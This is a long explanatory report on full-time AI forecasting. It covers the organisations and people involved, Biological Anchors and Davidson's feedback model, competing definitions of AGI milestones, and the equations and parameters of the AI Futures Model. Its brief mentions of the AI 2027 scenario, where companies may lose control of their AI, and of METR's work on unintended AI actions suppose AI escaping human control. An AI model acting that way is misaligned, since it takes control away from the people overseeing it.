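# Full-time AI forecasting: who does it, what they try to predict, and how far their models can be tested

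## Who works full time on forecasting advanced AI

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and what will happen after they do. Forecasters usually produce a timeline, which is a set of probabilities over dates for one event. That event is often the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it differently. Very few people work on the question as their main job, though many executives, academics and bloggers have put a date on AGI in passing.

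Organizations employ these few people because large decisions depend on their forecasts. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked one of its senior researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when human-level AI would arrive. The foundation probably held most of the money in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. The essay *Biological Anchors*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, said her answer was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

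Timelines have also changed what other organisations do. According to *Powerful Predictions*, a survey of who uses AI forecasts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to policy and public communication in 2023 because AI seemed likely to arrive before its technical research could bear fruit. Governments are slower customers. The same survey turned up only three government documents that cite the research group Epoch AI explicitly, though its author made a quick search with a chatbot's help and may have missed some. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that officials treat AGI the way defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, and prepare for it without first agreeing on how likely it is. (Their review comes from the policy institute RAND; language models drafted most of the text, and the human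 researchers directed and checked it.)

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Someone with a median of 2035 may still see a 15% chance of it happening in the next two years, and two people with the same median can disagree widely about the chances of very early or very late dates. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should occur. Forecasts of AGI's arrival can't be scored this way because there is no large set of past cases, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

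A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains with 3.6 times as much computation as the year before, and new algorithms make each unit of computation 3.0 times as effective, effective compute grows almost elevenfold. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An engineer who uses AI to finish a ten-hour job in four hours has an uplift of 2.5x.

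### What the organisations do

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes scenarios and builds timeline models. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (2025), a story told in dated steps in which AI companies automate their own research and may then lose control of the resulting AI. About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, as estimated by the podcast 80,000 Hours. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said five people had worked on the scenario roughly full time for more than half a year. They wrote one period at a time, and when they reached the strange parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and took ideas from what the players did. More than a hundred people commented on the draft. The group also maintains the AI Futures Model, which gives probabilities for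 when AI will automate coding and what comes after, and staff intend to update its forecasts regularly.

Epoch AI mostly gathers data. According to its page *Making sense of AI*, it began with a group of volunteers who in 2021 started recording how much computation went into training each notable model. It now keeps databases on chips, data centres and investment, tests new models, and combines many test scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of its staff also build models, such as GATE, which links AI capabilities to economic growth. Much of Epoch's influence on timelines is indirect, because other forecasters take their growth rates from its figures.

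METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do and, more recently, whether they might take actions no human intended. It devised the time-horizon metric, which Sarma and colleagues say doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace recently. METR does some modelling of its own, but its biggest contribution to timelines is probably its time-horizon data, which the original AI Futures Model used to estimate how much effective compute automated coding would need.

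The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts collect forecasts from other people. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and has organised tournaments in which experts compete with superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-run questions. AI Impacts surveys large numbers of published AI researchers.

For several other organisations, AI timelines are one interest among many. Forethought studies what might happen during a rapid transition to advanced AI and writes mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. AI Digest explains AI trends to the public and collects forecasts on near-term questions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project co-founded its parent organisation, Sage. The RAND Forecasting Initiative runs a crowd-forecasting platform on policy questions, but it is unclear how many of them concern AI.

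### How many people

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of AI forecasters, so this report uses its own, as of late 2026. It includes people whose main job, as their organisation describes it, is forecasting advanced AI. It excludes operations and communications staff, as well as people who mainly test existing models.

Five of the seven staff named by the AI Futures Project qualify as full-time forecasters: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead. Larsen and Halstead are arguable cases, because Larsen's latest major work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario that illustrates a policy recommendation, and Halstead is still finishing a mathematics degree. The membership also changes quickly. In September 2026 the project listed Miles Kodama in its core team and left Halstead out.

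Epoch's full-time forecasters are harder to count. Its staff page of March 2026, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, named 22 people, of whom nine were researchers, the head of data or the director. One of the nine, Jean-Stanislas Denain, has since moved to METR. Epoch AI's *Luke Emberson* profile describes a researcher who tracks and forecasts model capabilities, which clearly qualifies. Most of the other seven seem to do more data work than forecasting. Epoch therefore adds one person on a strict reading and eight on a generous one. None of METR's 27 named technical staff qualifies, given how METR describes its work.

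That makes six to thirteen people across the three organisations. Adding the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts, Forethought and employees of AI companies who forecast for internal use (Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario while at OpenAI) would probably still keep the total below fifty. The Epoch figure may soon be out of date, because Epoch AI announced in a mid-2026 advertisement for a *Head of People* that it would grow from around 30 staff to around 70 within eight months.

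*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. It classes only Epoch under forecasting, with 25 people across its two tables, or roughly 2% of the total. It lists the AI Futures Project, with five people, under advocacy. These numbers are rough, since the author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work and then made what the analysis calls an intuitive guess. One commenter thought the figure for Google DeepMind's safety team was too low.

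In the Sun interview, Kokotajlo explained why so few people forecast advanced AI full time. He said dozens of people could have matched his well-regarded 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. He added that people who never write down a forecast can't be shown to be wrong. The second reason may matter more than it sounds. When his team held a contest for rival scenarios, it drew about 15 entries, most of which he considered poor.

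### Biological Anchors and Davidson's model

Most current timeline models were developed from, or in opposition to, work that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Cotra (2020) shared this work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, for comment in September 2020, and it has been known as Biological Anchors ever since. It runs to more than 200 pages with appendices and is still titled a draft.

Her calculation has two sides. One is the amount of computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew that amount, so Cotra based her guesses, or anchors, on biology. Perhaps an AI as capable as a person needs about as much computing capacity as a human brain. At the high extreme, perhaps training it takes as much computation as all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a probability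 and, according to a summary by Epoch AI, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

To estimate the effective compute available in each future year, Cotra projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much companies would be willing to spend on a training run, and how quickly algorithms would improve. Her forecast is the date when the available compute exceeds the requirement. Because the requirement is a probability distribution, the date is too. She estimated a 10% chance by 2031 and a median of around 2050.

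The most useful post-mortem of Cotra's forecast is *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. Alexander, who runs the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027* and so has a stake in short timelines, but the key figures are Epoch's, taken from a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra did well on spending and chip prices, so she more or less foresaw the data centre boom. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch estimates about 200%. This and a few smaller errors in the same direction led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

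Small differences in a growth rate compound. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the anchors spread over something like twelve further factors of ten. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, crossing that distance takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes about 12. (Cotra's actual model lets growth slow down over time, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

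The 30% rested on little evidence. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of the earliest, AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve far more slowly on easy tasks like AlexNet's than at the frontier. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this component than on any other, and at least one critic at the time criticized the same passage.

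By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had originally pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote scientist does. Her forecast changed mainly because she came to think that AI able to automate most machine-learning research would be enough, since it would then speed up the development of everything else.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy at the time, built that feedback into a model in 2023. He kept the comparison between required and available compute and added AI's own labour to the supply side. As AI takes over a share of research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, which lets AI take over the next share sooner. Adding this feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also used the model to forecast takeoff, meaning here the time between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that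 can replace human researchers entirely. He found that under a wide range of assumptions this could take a few years, whereas many people had imagined decades.

Sarma and colleagues note that Davidson's results depend mostly on the speed and ceiling of automation, both of which are very uncertain, and that no one has systematically and independently replicated his model or Cotra's. Crox's review is a partial exception, since he reran Davidson's model with Epoch's growth rates and got AGI in 2030. Updating the inputs alone shifted the date by 13 years, which is a good reason to take the structure of such a model more seriously than its dates.

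### Careers and money

Some of the same people have worked at several of these organisations. Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD for AI Impacts in 2019, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, and later to OpenAI. He quit in 2024 because, he writes on the AI Futures Project blog, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, risking the loss of equity worth millions of dollars.

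Cotra went into grantmaking and led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024. She now works at METR on threat modelling and risk assessment for loss of control, according to its *Ajeya Cotra* profile. The counting rule therefore excludes her, although she wrote the field's founding report. Ege Erdil, first author of Epoch's GATE paper, left in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated work environments for training AI agents. Davidson later joined Forethought. Epoch's staff page lists Cotra and Davidson as non-staff and names Kokotajlo as a research advisor, so agreement between two of these groups may be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

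Philanthropy pays for most of the work. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, whom it does not name. METR has a wider group of funders, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models.

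Epoch depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, some 95% of the total for larger gifts with a stated sum. Almost half of that $47.8 million, $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work for organisations that include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, on condition that it keeps editorial control over anything it can publish. In one such project, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and was the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch AI staff have since called their late disclosure of the funding a mistake and conceded that OpenAI's access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's own models. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would give it more money in the futures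 where its work matters most.

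## Which events the forecasts are about

Two forecasters may mean different events by AGI, whether they both expect it in 2035 or seem to disagree by thirty years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly drop the term and forecast more precise events. The table lists these events alongside the other main targets, starting with those that cover the least work.

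| Event | What would count as its arrival | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding at an AI company |
| Superhuman coder | AI matches a coding staff who are all as good as the company's best, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous | Coding at an AI company |
| 99% automation of AI research | AI can do 99% of the work of AI research | AI research, including coding |
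| 99% of remote jobs automatable | AI could replace the people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs | Work done entirely at a computer |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Cognitive work |
| Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional | Cognitive work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All tasks, including physical ones |
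| Full automation of labour | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | All occupations |

### What each event requires

An Automated Coder only has to match a company's human coders. AI Futures imagines bringing the AI back to the present day and removing every human coder from an AI company. The AI qualifies if the company, using 5% of its computing power to run it, progresses as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. People and AI together might still be faster than AI alone, so a company could have an Automated Coder and still employ engineers.

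For *AI 2027*, the group used a version of this event called the superhuman coder. It involves 30 times as many coders working 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour before counting their greater skill. The group still treats this as only somewhat harder to achieve than an Automated Coder, presumably because a company can copy software and speed it up once it works.

AI research involves coding, but also deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill forecasters call research taste. The AI Futures Project calls an AI that can do both a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its taste must match that of the company's best human researcher, and it gets 1% of the company's computing power for this part of the work.

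Other forecasters set the target at 99% automation of AI research, which is harder to define because the percentage could refer to tasks, hours or pay. If AI took over 99% of today's hours but people still had to do the other 1%, one step after another, research could go at most 100 times as fast, however quickly AI did its share. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a June 2026 proposal to track this automation with a counterpart to the US government's catalogue of occupations.

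The automation of AI research gets attention as a forecasting target because of the feedback that Davidson modelled. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

TED-AI has to cover virtually all cognitive work, so it probably comes after the automation of AI research, which an AI might manage without matching human vision, for example. Under the AI Futures test, TED-AI has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, after which it must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States. It must be able to do any tenth of them at once with half of the country's AI computing power. This test puts TED-AI close to the 99% target for remote jobs, though its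 general definition compares it with top experts rather than ordinary employees.

Superintelligence covers the same work at a much higher level. The authors measure skill in standard deviations from the median professional, and their condition is

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median)].

If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median (roughly one person in 30,000), the AI has to be 12 above it. On a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 10³² would be that good. The formula conveys the size of the intended gap, but nobody could use it to check whether superintelligence had arrived.

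Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, runs two AGI questions that don't fit neatly into the table because each depends on a fixed set of tests. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), do well on a school maths exam and a set of language puzzles, and learn a difficult video game. The stronger question has a harder Turing test and adds a robotics task, assembling a model car. Sarma and colleagues argue that any criteria a website can check will be narrower than most ideas of AGI, which probably makes Metaculus's dates earlier than those from surveys.

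### Capability, deployment and effects

Every event in the table is the arrival of a capability, which happens when AI that can do the work exists, even if only the developer knows. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this from deployment, when people build the AI into widely used products, and from when it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security.

The delay between a new capability and its economic effects can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Computer scientists mostly forecast capabilities and economists mostly forecast effects, so someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

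Cotra asked when AI would transform the economy, but her 2050 median is for when that AI would be trained. Any delay between training the AI and transforming the economy would have to be added to that date.

In a 2023 written debate with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil gave separate dates for a capability and an effect. His median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote workers was 40 years away, or about 2063. His median for humanity using 1,000 times as much energy as it did then was 2177, more than a century later.

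Several definitions also set limits on cost or computing power. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, and an Automated Coder has to run on a twentieth of the company's computing power. An AI that could do all the work but cost ten times as much as human workers would therefore not count as HLMI, although it might worry a government just as much.

### Two dates from one survey

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

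If the respondents took both definitions literally, these dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 69 years later. The 2022 survey also had a gap, with 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest survey, researchers questioned in December 2024 gave 2042 and 2098, and the researchers who ran the survey still can't explain the gap.

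Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the difference between the two groups' forecasts. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to forecast when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations. The jobs they named make this last explanation less convincing, since computing and mathematics came up most often (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56).

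The question's wording matters much less for early dates. In the same 2023 forecasts, the chance of HLMI reached 10% by 2027 and the chance of full automation of labour reached 10% by 2037, a difference of ten years. A government preparing for early arrival can therefore worry less about which question the researchers answered than one planning around the median.

Sarma and colleagues get this comparison wrong in two ways. They say that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as capability, but both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues also describe HLMI in the 2023 survey as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, but that wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Each error makes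 the 69-year gap look more reasonable than it is. The human authors missed both errors when they checked the machine-drafted text.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

Forecasters can also agree on an event but make different assumptions about what happens before it. An unconditional forecast allows for everything that might happen, including wars, regulation and companies choosing to slow down. A conditional forecast covers only futures in which a stated assumption holds.

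In August 2026 the AI Futures authors announced that their future forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns from causes such as government action. They admitted that they had been unclear before. Their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about the question, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none.

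The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, her unconditional chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Her conditional median is 2030, but she thinks the Automated Coder probably won't arrive by then. Readers who take the group's new dates as plain predictions will tend to expect advanced AI earlier than the group does. The change also makes the new forecasts harder to compare with the group's older ones, and harder to score if a slowdown happens.

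The survey question about HLMI is conditional on human scientific activity continuing "without major negative disruption". This seems to rule out a catastrophe, but respondents must decide for themselves whether a law that slows AI research would count as such a disruption.

### How much definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that people disagree about AGI partly because they define it differently. They say large disagreements remain even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it in their summary.

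People given the same definition may still have different events in mind. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% of respondents said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is too small to reveal much about the field. Some of these researchers probably disagree about what current AI can do, but others may differ on how wide a "wide range" has to be.

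The 2023 debate is a better test, because the three forecasters had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject and answered the same fairly precise question. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote workers was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred a weaker endpoint than she did, but she thought the shared question removed most of that difference.

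The three forecasters made different assumptions about slowdowns. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year. Cotra included regulation and corporate caution among many things that might slow progress, while Erdil put more weight on obstacles he hadn't thought of. A delay of a few years could explain some of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Cotra's forecasts, but it could hardly explain the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's.

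Erdil explained his later date differently. He saw only a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured all or most of what mattered, and if it didn't, he knew of no other clear route to AGI. He said he would probably agree with Cotra if he fully accepted such models.

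## The AI Futures Project's model and its case for a few years

The AI Futures Model builds on Davidson's model and is more detailed. The AI Futures Project, which released it in December 2025, shares some of Erdil's doubt about such models. The group wrote that nobody should trust this or any other model completely, and that only some of its numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The group still thinks the model supports taking very short timelines seriously, and by November 2026 it expected AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027.

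### The case for writing the model down

Anyone who gives a date for AGI has weighed trends and arguments, usually in their head. The AI Futures Project argues that a written model lets others see that weighing. Readers can find an assumption they dispute, change it on the project's website and see how far the date moves. The group also found that modelling helped it work out which arguments deserve the most attention.

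An explicit model is also easier to correct. The December version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the project had revised its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Corrections to the model changed the forecast more than new evidence since April 2025 did. A sceptic could fairly object that a model whose forecast moves five years when corrected may need more corrections, and this is partly why Lifland expects the Automated Coder (AC) later than the model does. But intuitive forecasts presumably contain mistakes just as large, and nobody can find those by checking the calculations.

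The authors considered several other methods. They give little weight to expert surveys, because experts disagree and most seem not to have thought hard about the question. Another method extrapolates AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. The leading companies earned about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and at 4.1-fold annual growth they would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The authors give this method some weight, although every earlier technology boom has eventually levelled off.

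The AI Futures Project's researchers think fairly well of forecasts that compare computers with the brain. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used such comparisons around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec had used one in 1988 to predict it for 2010. By 2025, though, forecasters could measure what AI systems do, and the researchers thought trends in those measurements were a better guide to how much compute AGI needs.

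### The loop from compute to research and back

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model. Most of them fill in the details of a feedback loop like Davidson's, applied to software alone. Human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments produce research, which improves the software and so lets AI do more of the next round of research.

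The model's measure of capability is effective compute:

E = C × S

Here C is training compute and S is the efficiency of the software. The authors separately project a company's compute and human workforce, with slower growth in later years, and feed both projections into the model. The model then divides the compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

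share automated = 1.05 ÷ [1 + (H ÷ E)^v]

H is the effective compute at which the curve is halfway to its ceiling, and v sets how steeply it rises. In the model, an AC arrives when the curve crosses 100%. The ceiling is 105% because the authors think AI will eventually do every coding task, and a curve that levelled off at 100% would approach full automation without reaching it. METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

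The next step adds up the human and AI labour on each task, G, and combines the tasks:

total coding labour = [average of G^(−2)]^(−1/2)

This formula gives most weight to the slowest tasks. Suppose AI could do half of all coding tasks almost instantly and every human coder moved to the other half. Total coding labour would be about 2.8 times what humans alone supply, or about 32 times if AI could do 90% of the tasks. But each extra coder working in parallel helps a company less than the last, so the model takes roughly the square root of these figures, which gives 1.7 and 5.6.

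Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run:

X = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.15

L is coding labour after that discount, and K is experiment compute after its own discount, which makes ten times as much compute count as about 4.5 times as much. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour. Because ρ is negative, extra coders can only partly make up for a shortage of compute. Even with unlimited coders, there is a limit to how much a company with today's chips could speed up its research, and the authors' 90% range for that limit is 2 to about 200 times.

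Research taste, T, multiplies the value of the experiments, and the result drives software efficiency:

research effort R = T × X

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Lifland's median parameters in December put it at about 0.3. At that value, each time software became twice as efficient, the company would need about 24% more research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

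The authors run the model many times with parameters drawn from ranges they find plausible, and use the spread of results as their forecast. The table gives some of the most important values.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current growth in capability | 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Measurement |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | Measurement, plus a judgement about which part of the trend to extend |
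| Current coding uplift | 2x (Kokotajlo) | Judgement from company surveys, a METR study and a private estimate |
| Time horizon an AC needs | 1 year (Kokotajlo, April 2026), 125 years (Lifland, December 2025) | Guess |
| Research speed-up from unlimited coding labour | 2x to about 200x (90% range) | Judgement about a case nobody has observed |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves | 2.3 (Lifland), 2.69 (Halstead), 3 (Kokotajlo) | Past progress through the human range on other skills, plus early test results |

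The AI Futures Project can measure some of the model's inputs that describe today's AI, but it mostly has to guess the ones that describe future systems. Those guesses matter more for takeoff than for the date of the AC. Kokotajlo also trusts the model less on takeoff, because he thinks few people have studied the process and nobody understands it well.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

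Using the loop to predict when the AC will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute an AC needs. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project based this estimate only on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternative ways to estimate it, one based on coding uplift and the other on company revenue.

The time-horizon method relates past horizons to effective compute and extends the trend to the horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed widely about that horizon. In December Kokotajlo thought three years at 80% success would be enough, while Lifland's estimate was 125 years. At a steady doubling time of 5.5 months, which both used then, AI would take about two and a half years to get from the lower figure to the higher one.

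A 125-year requirement is less strange if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, as the AI Futures Project expects. Kokotajlo argues for this by comparing how much people and AI gain from extra time on a task. AI does better at first because it is quick, but people make better use of each further day, and the time horizon is the point where they catch up. Suppose AI starts 20 points ahead and people gain 5 points a day more than AI does. They catch up after 4 days. If they gain only 1 point a day more, they need 20 days, and at a tenth of a point they need 200. Once AI gains as fast as people do, people never catch up, and AI's time horizon is infinite.

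One reader, a physicist, objected that any real machine has finite limits, and that an AI with a horizon of ten years, or much less, could outdo every human coder. Kokotajlo agreed that someone could reasonably assume that every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and that AC requires a shorter horizon. He prefers to assume that each doubling takes less time than the last. In December, when he switched to equal doubling times and changed nothing else, his AC date moved five years later, to 2034.

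By August the authors considered these two problems, the unclear requirement and the dispute about shortening doublings, to be huge weaknesses. They had also found an error in how the model used the trend. It assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research, which was becoming less true. Uncorrected, this would have made the model underestimate how much effective compute each past gain in time horizon had taken, and so predict the AC too early.

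The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the ECI scores of AI models. The authors extend this relation to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an AC. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about one year of progress at the current rate. The authors expect revenue growth to slow soon and assume five- to sevenfold a year at present. They have to guess the final revenue figure, and revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to its customers.

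The AI Futures Project prefers coding uplift because it finds it easier to say how much an AC would speed up coding than how long a task the AC could finish or how much money its owner would earn. The project also expects uplift to grow close to exponentially until shortly before the AC, which makes the dispute about shortening doubling times matter less. Time horizon is still easier to measure, though. In December, Kokotajlo had already said that uplift would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed.

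In the full model, the authors enter the current uplift and how fast it is growing, which determine the shape of the automation curve. The model then calculates the effective compute at which AI could do all the coding alone.

Each author runs the model separately with each method, then combines the three forecasts using their own weights, with the most weight on uplift. The combined chance of an AC by a given date is the weighted average of the three chances. For example, with made-up weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and chances of 60%, 40% and 50% by the end of 2028, the combined chance would be 52%.

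In August, all three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method only sets the level of capability an AC needs, and the same projections of compute and research determine when AI reaches it. The authors also chose many of the inputs by judgement. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they concede they may have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the output of a simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

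### The uplift calculation

That simple model has only three parameters, and the authors say it gives similar results to the full one. It tracks uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. If that quantity doubles every D months, the wait for the AC is

months = D × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at the AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take 21 months, which puts the AC in about May 2028. This date depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift.

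| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The 4x is an average of what Anthropic employees reported in an internal survey in April 2026. The 1.04x is the low end of the results from a METR study whose researchers thought the results were too low, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly the lowest believable value. The predicted dates for the AC from these two starting points are more than two and a half years apart.

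The end point matters much less. In the median case of the full model, uplift reaches 32x at the AC, and using that figure instead of 20x would delay Kokotajlo's date by only three and a half months. This is uplift's main practical advantage over time horizons, where Kokotajlo's and Lifland's end points were years apart.

There is little evidence for the 5-month doubling time. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25x with a model from September 2025 and at 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower. With a 3.5-month doubling time, his AC date would move up to about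 November 2027.

The two survey results are also hard to compare. The first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. Small errors in the first result matter a lot, because the calculation uses only the part above 1x. If the true figure in September 2025 had been 1.5x, the raw doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of 2. Employees may exaggerate too, but the authors point out that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration had changed over time.

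One reader of the August update questioned whether uplift can predict an AC at all. AI might multiply every engineer's output and still produce nothing without an engineer, in which case the company would keep its engineers however high uplift rose. The model rules this out by assuming that its automation curve has a ceiling above 100%. That assumption is probably right in the long run, but past growth in uplift comes from tasks that AI could already help with, so it is weak evidence of how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

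### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

Once AI does all the coding, further coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The speed of takeoff then depends mostly on research taste. The model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had a taste of 3.7, so each of their experiments was worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's.

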